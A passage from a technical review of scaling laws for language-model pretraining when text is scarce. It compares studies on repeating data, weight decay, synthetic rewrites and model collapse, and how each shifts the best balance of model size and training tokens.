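and hardly depends on model size. The formula gives between 5 and 6 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and almost 11 at 300. Under the 2023 effective-token formula, repeats would not lose half their average value until about 25 epochs. The two teams' methods may explain much of this gap. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay to discourage memorization, and Muennighoff and colleagues had left the most harmful repetition out of their fit.

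Chai and Xiong also compared each repeated run with a run of the same length on fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte, was

0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (k − 1)N/U.

Lovelace and colleagues used the same quantity, z, in their penalty. The two teams used different corpora and optimizers, so their agreement is good evidence that z captures most of the harm from repeating a whole corpus.

It also explains why text can be repeated for more epochs in longer training runs. When unique text per parameter doubles, the extra loss from repetition roughly halves. The benefit of fresh text shrinks much more slowly, so repeated text compares better with fresh text.

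To find the best split of compute between model size and epochs for a fixed corpus, Chai and Xiong combined this cost with a Chinchilla formula fitted to their single-epoch runs. The best ratio was 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, slightly below the 25 they found for fresh text. Model size and epochs should therefore grow together, each roughly with the square root of compute. With 500 million unique tokens, this growth continues until the model has 164 million parameters and makes 5.3 passes, at 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Beyond that point, more compute raised the predicted loss for every split within the range they studied.

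Up to that point, a developer could ignore repetition when choosing the model size. Treating repeated tokens as new would make the model up to a fifth too small but would raise the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte.

These ratios are far above the 0.7 tokens per parameter in the best run by Lovelace and colleagues, mostly because the studies cover different compute budgets. With the same 500 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues used about four and eight times the compute at which Chai and Xiong's path ends. Chai and Xiong's grid had no ratios below 5, so they could not have found the much larger models that make use of this extra compute. The usual ratio therefore seems to work until more passes over the data stop helping, and after that a developer with spare compute needs a much larger model.

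### How the trend with model size depends on what stays fixed

Some researchers have reported that larger models tolerate less repetition, while others have found that size has little effect or that larger models tolerate more. Chai and Xiong reproduced all three patterns by changing which quantity they held constant.

| Held constant | Range of model sizes | Result as models grew |
|---|---|---|
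| Unique tokens (U = 1 billion) | 127 million to 2 billion | Best number of epochs fell from 15.3 to 3.6 |
| Unique tokens per parameter (U/N = 2.5) | 23 million to 1.2 billion | Best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 |
| Training tokens per parameter (D/N = 20) | 45 million to 1.2 billion | Extra loss from repetition fell by a third |

The results are for web text, and the formula for z explains them. If U is constant, doubling N doubles z, so a larger model overfits after fewer epochs. If U/N is constant, N cancels and z depends only on the number of epochs. If D/N is constant, U equals D/k and

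z = k(k − 1)/(D/N),

so model size again drops out.

The small advantage of larger models in the last case comes from how the researchers counted parameters. They set D/N without counting embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, but the cost of repetition depends on all parameters. Embeddings make up a smaller share of a large model, so z falls slightly as models grow. (In this experiment, half the training tokens came from a subset that the model saw eight times, and the rest were new.)

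A developer who finds in a small trial that four epochs work best can therefore use four epochs for a larger model only if the corpus grows with the model. With the same corpus, fewer epochs work best for the larger model.

### Whether more text per parameter makes repeats more valuable

In Chai and Xiong's runs, repeated tokens became more valuable as training tokens per parameter rose. With eight epochs, the average repeated token had zero or negative value at 5 tokens per parameter and was worth about 0.65 fresh tokens at 300.

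*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found the opposite with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. It uses the effective-token formula but lets R vary with the amount of text and the size of the model:

R ∝ (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41).

Under this fit, a tenfold increase in unique tokens per parameter would cut the maximum benefit of repetition, relative to corpus size, by about 60 percent. Extrapolating from the fit, the paper finds that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio. Larger models, or models with more text per parameter, should make fewer passes over the data.

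One study measures tokens per parameter as D/N and the other as U/N. These ratios are proportional for a given number of epochs, so the results still conflict.

Chai and Xiong's measurements are more reliable on this point than the estimates in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. *Bridging* derives the value of repeats from a formula whose typical error on single-epoch runs is about 4 percent of the loss, several times the 0.5 percent increase in loss from training for four epochs in the 2023 comparison. Where more text barely lowers the loss, small errors in the loss also become large errors in effective tokens. When Chai and Xiong derived the value from a formula fitted to their own runs, they found no consistent trend, although the measured curves showed a clear rise.

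An effective-token formula also can't predict a higher loss after several passes than after one, because it never gives repeats a negative value. But the loss was higher after several passes in 21 of the 80 runs for which Chai and Xiong had trained a matching single-pass model.

Differences in weight decay may also explain some of the conflict. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* tuned weight decay, going as high as 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used none. Models with little text per parameter overfit most easily, so leaving out weight decay would make repeats look especially bad for those models. With well-chosen weight decay, the rise that Chai and Xiong measured might be smaller or disappear.

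### Which text to repeat and how

The number of useful passes also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, and the loss on each kept falling for four or eight epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. In general, heavy repetition hurt the loss more on sources with more predictable words.

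*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found no universal limit on repetition. Repeated mathematical text could largely replace new mathematical text. Two passes over Wikipedia did little harm, but more passes raised the loss substantially. Muennighoff and colleagues found that developers can also supplement scarce English text with code. Replacing up to half of the training tokens with Python code did not lower average scores on their language tasks.

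Repeats do less harm when they are far apart. Chai and Xiong split a corpus into pieces and compared going through the whole corpus several times with repeating each piece several times in a row. Repeating each piece in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, although the models processed the same tokens.

Many copies of a few documents can also do more damage than a few passes over everything. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used new text for nine tenths of the training tokens and a small set of repeated documents for the other tenth. They varied the size of that set and the number of repeats while keeping the total fixed.

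The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a set of a few million tokens repeated roughly 100 to 150 times. Training on fresh text would have reached the same loss with 67 percent of the compute. For a model a tenth as large, the figure was 81 percent.

Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so the peak may not be specific to language models. A model can presumably memorize a tiny set using little of its capacity, and a large set repeated a few times is almost like new text. A set of intermediate size can take up much more capacity.

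These results also cast doubt on the claim by Ardalani and colleagues that removing exact duplicates made training 100 times as compute-efficient. In the worst case that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured, replacing the repeated documents with new ones would have a compute multiplier of only about 1.5. Ardalani and colleagues removed a larger share of their text, 17 percent compared with 10 percent, and the damage from repetition grows with model size, but these differences seem far too small to explain a hundredfold gain.

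### Weight decay as a remedy for overfitting

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model can become when text is scarce and compute is not. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though they tuned the number of epochs for each.

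They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for the model with 150 million parameters to 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss kept falling as the models grew to 1.4 billion parameters. The Chinchilla rule prescribes 10 million parameters for 200 million tokens, so the largest model was 140 times the prescribed size. It trained for eight epochs, which comes to about 1.1 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats.

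The researchers also trained several models separately and combined them into an ensemble by averaging their scores for each possible next token. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

Kim and colleagues estimated a lowest possible loss of 3.17 by extrapolating first to an unlimited number of models and then to models of unlimited size. The best loss with standard weight decay was 3.75, and the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. No real system used text this efficiently. The best ensemble they trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model with well-chosen weight decay did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times as much.

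These savings in text require a lot of compute. Training the single model took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as one pass over the same text with a model of the size the Chinchilla rule prescribes. Kim and colleagues reduced the compute needed at inference by training one 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage, but this method still requires training the ensemble first.

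Stronger weight decay has a cost when text is plentiful. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70 percent but increased the loss of models that saw their text only once. With 250 million unique tokens, their formula put the break-even point at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. They then trained the best model for each setting at larger budgets:

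| Unique tokens (millions) | Compute (FLOP) | Weight decay | Parameters (billions) | Epochs | Tokens per parameter | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 × 10^19 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 0.17 | 23.13 |
| 250 | 1 × 10^19 | 1.0 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 20.34 |
| 500 | 3 × 10^19 | 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 18.16 |
| 500 | 3 × 10^19 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.8 | 16.63 |

The text and the compute are the same within each pair, but the predicted best ratio differs by a factor of nine in the first pair and four in the second. The best ratio therefore depends on the training method as well as the text. So does the constant R in the effective-token formula. Lovelace and colleagues fitted R to their runs and got 7.8 with weak weight decay and 14 with strong.

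Strong weight decay may also call for a different formula. In the Chinchilla formula, a larger corpus lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained well-regularized models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, and found that a larger corpus helped larger models more. A formula in which the benefit of more text depends on model size fitted their results much better.

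Xu and colleagues also trained models on copies of the text with randomly hidden tokens, in addition to the normal text. When combined with strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as many unique tokens. Other changes to the training method could therefore shift the results again.

It is uncertain how well these findings apply to large models. The largest runs by Muennighoff and colleagues used about 10^22 FLOP, but later formulas come from much smaller experiments. The biggest test by Lovelace and colleagues used 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Chai and Xiong trained models of at most 2 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens.

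Weight decay may also help at a larger scale. In the filtering experiments by Fang and colleagues, doubling it improved models with 12.6 billion parameters trained for ten passes over the same text. This supports using more weight decay for repeated text, but it doesn't establish the best setting or the best model size.

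## Experiments with synthetic text

Models trained on a mixture of natural text and rewrites usually reach a lower loss than models trained on natural text alone. The best share of rewrites depends on the budget, the natural corpus and the test. The best number of tokens per parameter hardly depends on that share. It changes mainly when rewriting uses a large part of the compute or when natural text is so scarce that training has to repeat it.

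### A loss floor that depends on the share of rewrites

Roberts and colleagues mixed pages from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web text, with rewrites of such pages by the open model SmolLM2-1.7B. Each rewrite turned a page into a mathematical explanation, a list of questions and answers, a table or a tutorial. They left out natural pages from 2023 or later, because language models may have written some of them. At each of five compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes, varying the fraction of rewrites from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured loss in bits per byte on Paloma, a benchmark that averages over 16 sources, including encyclopedic text, social media and code.

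They then fitted this law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(f) + F(f, D, U).

The size and text penalties are the usual ones. F is the overfitting penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, adapted to mixtures, and it is zero unless the model repeats natural text. The new part is a loss floor that depends on the rewrite fraction:

E(f) = E₀ − λ_n ln[1 − (1 − ρ_n)f] − λ_s ln[ρ_s + (1 − ρ_s)f].

The formula comes from the argument that a model with unlimited size and text would imitate its training mixture exactly, so its remaining loss depends on how well the mixture covers the test text. Natural pages cover part of the test text better, and rewrites cover the rest better. The constants λ_n and λ_s weight these two parts. ρ_n is the density of rewrites relative to natural text in the part that natural text covers better, and ρ_s is the density of natural text relative to rewrites in the other part. As rewrites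 replace natural text in the mixture, the first logarithm raises the loss and the second lowers it.

The fitted constants give these floors:

| Rewrite fraction | Loss floor (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.806 |
| 0.10 | 0.730 |
| 0.32 | 0.723 |
| 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.790 |

Using rewrites for 10 percent of the training data gives more than 90 percent of the possible gain, and the loss floor hardly changes between 10 and 50 percent. The best fraction, about 33 percent if the compute for rewriting is ignored, is therefore much less certain than the benefit of including some rewrites.

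### How rewriting can change the best split

Since f does not appear in the size or text penalty, free rewrites would leave the best N and D unchanged as long as no natural text repeats. But rewriting costs compute. With a rewriter of N_r parameters, the total budget is

C = 6ND + 4N_r fD = 6D(N + ⅔fN_r).

A developer therefore pays for every training token as if the model had ⅔fN_r additional parameters, and those parameters do nothing to lower the loss. Let x be the cost of rewriting divided by the cost of training, which is 2fN_r/(3N). At the best split,

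(1 + x)αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Without rewriting, x is zero and the condition is the same as for ordinary text. With rewriting, each token takes more compute, so the best choice is a larger model trained on fewer tokens. For the same training compute, the optimal tokens-per-parameter ratio is multiplied by (1 + x)^(−2/(α+β)).

Rewriting with SmolLM2-1.7B at a rewrite fraction of 0.32 takes 12 percent as much compute as training a 3-billion-parameter model, but only 1.6 percent as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the best ratio falls by 27 percent for the smaller model and by less than 5 percent for the larger one. The full law that Roberts and colleagues fitted predicts smaller shifts because it adds a penalty for departing from the usual split.

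The falling cost also explains why the best rewrite fraction rises with compute. This table uses the model sizes that their law recommends for natural text:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size (billions) | Cost of 32 percent rewrites, relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 0.29 | 125% |
| 10^19 | 0.55 | 66% |
| 10^20 | 1.9 | 19% |
| 10^21 | 6.5 | 6% |
| 10^22 | 22 | 1.6% |

At the smallest budget, rewriting a third of the text would take more compute than training the model, and the best fraction of rewritten text is under 10 percent. At 10^22 FLOP, the compute needed for rewriting is almost negligible, and the best fraction is 32 percent, close to what it would be if rewriting took no compute.

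The law assumes that the rewrite fraction f affects only the floor, and the researchers tested this by fitting a separate optimum for each value of f. The assumption is not exactly true. The optimum shifted most at 80 percent rewrites, where the best number of training tokens was 1.2 times the number for natural text. Since more tokens mean a smaller model at the same compute, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was about 1.4 times as high. Ignoring these shifts raised the loss by at most 0.0015 bits per byte, while the rewrites themselves lowered it by about 0.08.

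The choice of test affects the optimal number of tokens per parameter much more than the rewrite fraction does. At 10^22 FLOP, separate fits gave 3 for Paloma, about 8 for question answering and for mathematics, and 18 for code. The natural corpus also matters. The constants for natural text give about 5 tokens per parameter at 10^19 FLOP for both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, a broader filtered web corpus, but at 10^22 FLOP they give about 3 for FineWeb-Edu and 9 for DCLM. This gap is uncertain because all but one of the runs for each fit used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, but it is far larger than any effect of the rewrite fraction.

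### Testing the forecast at 10^22 FLOP

Roberts and colleagues tested the law by training four models with 21.9 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each, using different rewrite fractions. Training each model took about 10^22 FLOP, 33 times the largest compute budget used to make the forecast.

| Rewrite fraction | Paloma loss | Mathematics loss | Code loss | Question-answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
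| 0 | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 0.32 | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 1 | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |

The predicted fraction of 0.32 gave the lowest Paloma loss, and all four losses were within 1.4 percent of the forecast. The test confirms that a mixture is better than either kind of text alone, but it can't confirm that 0.32 is the best fraction. The losses at 0.32 and 0.50 differ by only 0.005, which is less than the forecast's error, and the researchers trained no model with a fraction between 0 and 0.32.

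They also trained models at the predicted optimum for other tests. The law was less accurate there, and losses exceeded its forecasts by 4 percent for question answering, 14 percent for mathematics and 32 percent for code. The researchers suggest this was because they had tuned their training settings for Paloma and because code was rare even in the rewrites.

The gains on Paloma are uneven. The loss on programming languages fell from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for a third of the average improvement. RedPajama, a mixed corpus, accounts for another seventh, and most of the rest comes from social media. On C4, ordinary web text, the loss rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.828. Rewrites thus helped most with the kinds of text that educational web pages lack. SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of code and mathematics, and some of what it learned probably reached the new models through its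 rewrites. Question-answering accuracy hardly changed with a mixture and fell with rewrites alone.

Rewrites help less when the natural corpus is stronger. On DCLM, the best fraction of rewrites was about 8 percent, and the gain was only 0.006 bits per byte, a fourteenth of the gain on FineWeb-Edu. The researchers ran this comparison at no more than 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP.

The efficiency gain is uncertain as well. In one fit, a model trained only on natural text at 10^22 FLOP would need 5 times as many tokens to match the best mixture. A fit to a somewhat different set of runs gave 12 times as many, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 45.

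The model with 32 percent rewrites also had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 Paloma sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. The rewriter's own loss is therefore not a strict limit, but the rewriter was easier to beat than this result suggests. The new model had 13 times as many parameters, and even the model without rewrites had a lower loss than the rewriter on 6 sources. The rewriter was also the version of SmolLM2 trained to follow instructions, and that training had made it worse at predicting most ordinary text. The new model had a lower loss than the original version of SmolLM2 on only 3 sources.

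### When the natural text runs out

A frontier developer may have little good text left and no stronger model to rewrite it. Roberts and colleagues simulated this situation with 5 billion natural tokens and models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over those tokens. They then used 4,000 examples from a much stronger model, GLM-5.2, to teach it to rewrite. The examples totaled only 7 million tokens, too few to pass on much outside knowledge.

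The budgets ranged from 3 to 24 times the compute for one pass over the natural text, and included the cost of rewriting. With the rewriter as large as the target model, a budget of w passes pays for

D = 3wU/(3 + 2f)

training tokens. A budget of 24 passes therefore pays for 120 billion tokens of repeated natural text. With 71 percent rewrites, it pays for only 81 billion tokens, made up of 58 billion tokens of rewrites, each seen once, and a little under five passes over the natural text.

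The smaller number of tokens was worth more. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the Paloma losses at the largest budget were:

| Training text | Loss |
|---|---|
| Natural text only, end of training | 1.512 |
| Natural text only, best point during training | 1.241 |
| Rewrites only | 1.264 |
| 71 percent rewrites | about 1.16 |

At every model size, the best mixture had a lower loss than the best run on natural text alone, even when the researchers allowed the natural-text run to stop early. For the largest model, the best observed fraction of synthetic text rose from 13 percent at the smallest budget to 71 percent at the largest. At budgets not used to fit the law, loss was at most 1.14 percent higher with the fraction the law predicted than with the best observed fraction.

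The compute budgets exclude training the rewriter, which takes as much compute as one more pass over the natural text. Including it would weaken the case for rewriting at the smallest budget but matter little at the larger ones, where extra compute no longer helped the models trained on natural text.

The runs also offer some evidence in favor of larger models. The researchers compared models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters with similar total compute and the same rewrite fraction, and the larger model had the lower loss in 17 of 18 pairs. In one of these pairs, the smaller model trained on 45 repeated tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 5. In the pairs that used rewrites, the larger model's rewrites also came from a larger rewriter, which may have helped it. The pairs without rewrites avoid this problem and support the advice of Lovelace and colleagues to use larger models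 and fewer passes when text is scarce.

A better rewriter made little difference at the best mixture of natural and rewritten text. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on rewrites from a 3-billion-parameter rewriter, instead of one its own size, closed at most 22 percent of the gap to the larger target model. With rewrites alone, it closed 52 percent at a budget of 12 passes. Natural text seems to make up for much of what a weak rewriter loses.

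### Why another study prefers repetition

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about rewriting and repetition. Its law applies the effective-token formula to both repeated and rewritten text, so R is the most that the additional tokens can be worth, in multiples of the original corpus. R falls as (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41) for repeated text, but much faster for rewrites, as (U/N)^(−1.52) × N^(−1.30). Rewriting should therefore be better than repetition for small models with little text, and worse for large models or plentiful text.

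At 20 unique tokens per parameter, repetition and rewriting break even at about 94 million parameters. Rewriting is clearly better below 50 million, and repetition is clearly better above 190 million. But Roberts and colleagues found that rewrites helped at every size from 550 million to 3 billion.

Their larger models had very few unique tokens per parameter, which might seem to explain this. The next table shows the results of applying the fitted constants from *Bridging* to its standard case and to the four models with 5 billion natural tokens.

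| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Limit for repetition (R) | Limit for rewrites (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 20 | 14 | 35 |
| 190 million | 20 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 600 million | 20 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 550 million | 9.1 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 837 million | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 billion | 5.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 billion | 1.7 | 5.9 | 3.9 |

The gap narrows when text is scarcer, but the law still favors repetition for all four models, so the number of unique tokens per parameter can't explain the conflict alone. The evidence for the conflict is strongest for the model with 550 million parameters, because the other three are larger than any model used to fit the law.

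Differences between the rewriters don't explain it either. *Bridging* used SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct and nearly the same rewriting styles as Roberts and colleagues. The rewriters that Roberts and colleagues trained on 5 billion tokens were worse. When two language models compared rewrites of the same pages, they preferred these rewriters' versions to SmolLM2's in only 28 to 39 percent of cases. Yet the weaker rewriters produced the more favorable result. Roberts and colleagues also counted the compute used for rewriting, which should have made their result less favorable than that of *Bridging*, which did not count it.

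Tuning probably explains part of the conflict. *Bridging* tuned the learning rate and weight decay for repeated text. Roberts and colleagues tuned their settings on a small model and adjusted them by formula for longer runs and larger batches. They describe no separate tuning for repeated text, and their runs on natural text began to overfit after three passes.

Their fitted law can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters. Suppose better settings cut the overfitting penalty by 70 percent, as stronger weight decay did for Lovelace and colleagues, and had no other effect. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best loss on natural text would fall from about 1.23 to 1.18. The best mixture at the largest budget also repeats natural text, so its loss would fall from 1.16 to about 1.14. The advantage of rewriting would shrink from about 0.07 to 0.04 bits per byte, and the best rewrite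 fraction would fall from 57 percent to around 40 percent. Tuning alone would probably not reverse the result.

The test text is likely the other main cause. *Bridging* measured loss on held-out documents from Dolma-3, the corpus that also supplied the natural training text. Under the law that Roberts and colleagues fitted, this is the least favorable test for rewrites, because no mixture can have a lower floor than natural text alone if the test text has the same distribution as the natural text. Paloma contains many sources that differ from educational web pages, so rewrites have more room to help.

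Results on question answering support this explanation. For the 550-million-parameter model, natural text alone was best at seven of the eight budgets. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it was best only up to six passes. On mathematics and code, mixtures did better at every size and budget. Whether repetition or rewriting works better thus depends on the test, even for the same models. To settle the matter, researchers would have to tune the weight decay for both methods and measure the results on both kinds of test text.

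*Bridging* also extrapolates from models of up to 600 million parameters to predict that rewriting becomes ineffective at 7 billion or more. The 22-billion-parameter runs are at most indirect evidence against this prediction, because they compared rewrites with fresh natural text, not with repeated text. They conflict more directly with the law's assumption that a rewritten token can't be worth more than a fresh one, since replacing a third of the fresh text with rewrites considerably lowered the loss on Paloma as a whole.

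### Mixtures near 30 percent

Kang and colleagues also found a best rewrite fraction of about 30 percent, using a different natural corpus (unfiltered Common Crawl) and a different rewriter (a 7-billion-parameter model). Their target models had up to 3 billion parameters. At larger data budgets, models trained on a mix with one third rewrites reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on natural text. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on natural text.

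The 30 percent figure is approximate. To find the best fraction of synthetic text, the researchers trained about 400 models with ten different percentages, but none between 20 and 50 percent, so they had to infer the best value within that range. Their main experiments did include mixtures with 33 percent. For encyclopedia-style rewrites, the best fraction stayed near 30 percent at every scale. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50 percent in small runs to 30 percent in larger ones.

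Roberts and colleagues found instead that the best fraction rises with the compute budget. Much of the difference arises because they counted the compute used for rewriting, which Kang and colleagues did not. When Roberts and colleagues also left it out, their best fraction was about 33 percent at every budget. This close agreement with Kang and colleagues may be partly a coincidence, since Roberts and colleagues' result on DCLM was only 8 percent.

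Counting the compute used for rewriting would reduce the reported speed-up. If a 7-billion-parameter model writes the rewrites, and they make up one third of the training data for a 1-billion-parameter model, rewriting takes about one and a half times as much compute as training. A speed-up of 5 to 10 times then becomes 2 to 4 times. The reduction is smaller if the model being trained is larger, or if the developer uses the same rewrites to train several models.

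A smaller rewriter would also use less compute, but quality can drop if it is too small. Kang and colleagues compared rewriters with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Rewrites from the 8-billion-parameter model were consistently better than those from the smallest. The largest rewriter did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, and did worse on encyclopedia-style text. They tested this only with a 1-billion-parameter target model trained on 5 billion tokens.

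In their experiments, a mixture with two thirds rewrites was slightly better than one with one third as the amount of text grew and model size stayed fixed, but slightly worse as the model grew and the amount of text stayed fixed. A high share of rewrites therefore seems to suit longer training somewhat better than larger models, which would raise the best number of tokens per parameter. This agrees with the small shift toward more tokens that Roberts and colleagues found at 80 percent rewrites.

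### Synthetic mathematics and its apparent plateau

Rewriting preserves the content of a single document, but a developer can also combine ideas from several documents into new text. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes SynthLLM, which does this for mathematics. It extracts topics and concepts from web pages, links those that often occur together, and samples combinations of them. One language model writes a question about each combination, and another writes the answer.

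The researchers trained existing Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 7.4 million such examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. They described the error rate on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the formula

L = E + B/(D_l + D^β),

where D_l represents what the model had already learned about the task before this training. From the fitted curves, they concluded that improvement slows after about 300 billion synthetic tokens. They estimated that the 8-billion-parameter model would approach its best result with 1 trillion tokens and the 3-billion-parameter model with 4 trillion.

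| Model | 4.5 billion tokens (measured) | 300 billion (predicted) | 1 trillion (predicted) | 4 trillion (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 60.0% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 71.3% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

The plateau is extrapolated from the fitted curve, 67 times beyond the largest dataset that Qin and colleagues used, and no run has confirmed it. The curves also predict that the smaller model will overtake the larger one, which seems implausible for models from the same family and suggests that the fitted limits are wrong. The formula also omits the compute from the models' earlier training on a large amount of other text. The finding that the larger model needs fewer synthetic tokens therefore gives no estimate of the best tokens-per-parameter ratio in pretraining.

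In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers started with only 2,000 documents and generated up to 300,000 questions with each of several methods. Accuracy stopped improving when they only rephrased existing questions, but it kept rising when they recombined concepts. Developers may therefore get more from a small corpus by varying the content as well as the wording.

### How the loss of rare patterns changes scaling

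Training on the output of earlier models can also make a model worse, which researchers call model collapse. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out how model collapse changes scaling laws. They started from Hutter's memorizing learner, whose error on natural text falls as D^(−s/(1+s)), where s is larger when pattern frequencies fall more steeply.

A language model that writes text tends to leave out rare patterns. It may never have seen some of them, and developers usually adjust the sampling to favor likely tokens. Suppose that only the k most common patterns survive. A learner trained on this text can never learn the rest, which make up a share of natural text proportional to k^(−s). Its error on natural text is therefore roughly

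D^(−s/(1+s)) + k^(−s).

Once D reaches about k^(1+s), more synthetic text no longer helps. If the generator was trained on D₀ examples, it has learned roughly D₀^(1/(1+s)) patterns, and the second term becomes D₀^(−s/(1+s)). This is roughly the generator's error, so a model trained only on the generator's text can't outperform the generator.

For example, let s be one half and ignore the constant factors. A generator trained on a million natural examples has an error of 0.01. A second model trained on a million examples from that generator has an error of 0.02, and even unlimited synthetic text would only reduce this to 0.01. If each new model trains on a million examples from the one before, every generation adds 0.01. After five generations of synthetic text, the error is 0.06, which a model could reach with fewer than 5,000 natural examples.

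Because k^(−s) depends on neither N nor D, it works like a higher loss floor and doesn't change the best split. The result is different if rare patterns become rarer without disappearing. Suppose their frequencies in synthetic text fall more steeply, with s′ in place of s, where s′ is larger. The error then falls as D^(−s/(1+s′)), so the text exponent is smaller. (The paper describes a narrowed tail as having a smaller Zipf exponent, but its formula implies slower learning only if that exponent is larger.)

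A smaller text exponent changes the best ratio. If s is 0.5 and s′ is 0.75, the text exponent falls from 0.33 to 0.29. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, the size exponent would stay at 0.5, so the best ratio would rise 3.5-fold for every hundredfold increase in compute, instead of 2.5-fold. The preference for more tokens at high rewrite fractions would fit this explanation, but it is small and could have other causes.

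Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When the training answers came from an earlier model, improvement leveled off as predicted, and the new model failed to learn some rarer divisors that a model trained on correct data learned. They also fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text and then on text from successive generations of the model.

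### Replacing natural text or adding to it

In this theory, even a small share of natural text eventually ends the plateau. If a share p of the examples is natural, the plateau lasts until D is about k^(1+s)/p, and afterwards the error falls as (pD)^(−s/(1+s)), because only the natural examples help with rare patterns. If s is 1/2, replacing 90% of a natural corpus with synthetic text would eventually leave the error about twice as high as with the full natural corpus. If a developer instead adds synthetic text to the full natural corpus, the rare patterns remain, and the addition can't raise the error of a learner that only memorizes correct answers. Dohmatob and colleagues found that the sudden recovery after a plateau is weaker when several answers are possible, as in ordinary language.

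A real model can also learn errors from synthetic text or give too much weight to its style. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on children's stories in which replacing as little as 1 percent of the text caused collapse in a model with 124 million parameters. But in their own larger experiments, which kept the number of training tokens constant, replacing a third of the natural text with rewrites lowered the loss. Roberts and colleagues found the same at 10^22 FLOP, though replacing all of the natural text removed most of the benefit.

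Their experiments with 5 billion natural tokens are closer to the case of adding text. The developer keeps the whole natural corpus, and rewrites replace further passes over it. The model with 71 percent rewrites was still trained on each natural page almost five times, enough to retain rare patterns, and did much better than a model trained on rewrites alone.

All of these experiments cover a single generation, so they don't show what would happen if developers trained new rewriters on rewritten text, used them to rewrite that text again and gradually lost the originals.

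### Why rewriting is different from free generation

A rewriter has the original document in its input, so it can copy a rare name or number that it would never have produced from memory. The theory of collapse assumes instead that every pattern comes from what the generator has learned. In one example from the study by Kang and colleagues, the rewrite of a sales page for a car part keeps the manufacturer, the model years and both performance figures. Few of these details would appear in text that a model wrote freely about cars.

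In the same study, the researchers also had the 7-billion-parameter model write textbooks. It outlined each textbook from a web page, then wrote the chapters from the outline alone. Models trained only on these textbooks did notably worse than models trained on natural text. Those trained on a mixture with one third textbooks overtook the natural-text models after about 20 billion tokens, but those trained on two thirds textbooks remained worse. The rewrites used the same generator and source of web pages, so a plausible reason for the different results is that the model wrote the chapters without seeing the original page. However, the textbooks also differed from the rewrites in style, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

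Rewriting still loses some information and can introduce errors. In one example published by Roberts and colleagues, SmolLM2 shortened a long page about an African development program to a single paragraph, left out how the program is governed, and added a founding date of 1999 that is not in the original. Rewrites from their smaller models included arithmetic mistakes and invented details. The researchers did not measure how common such errors are.

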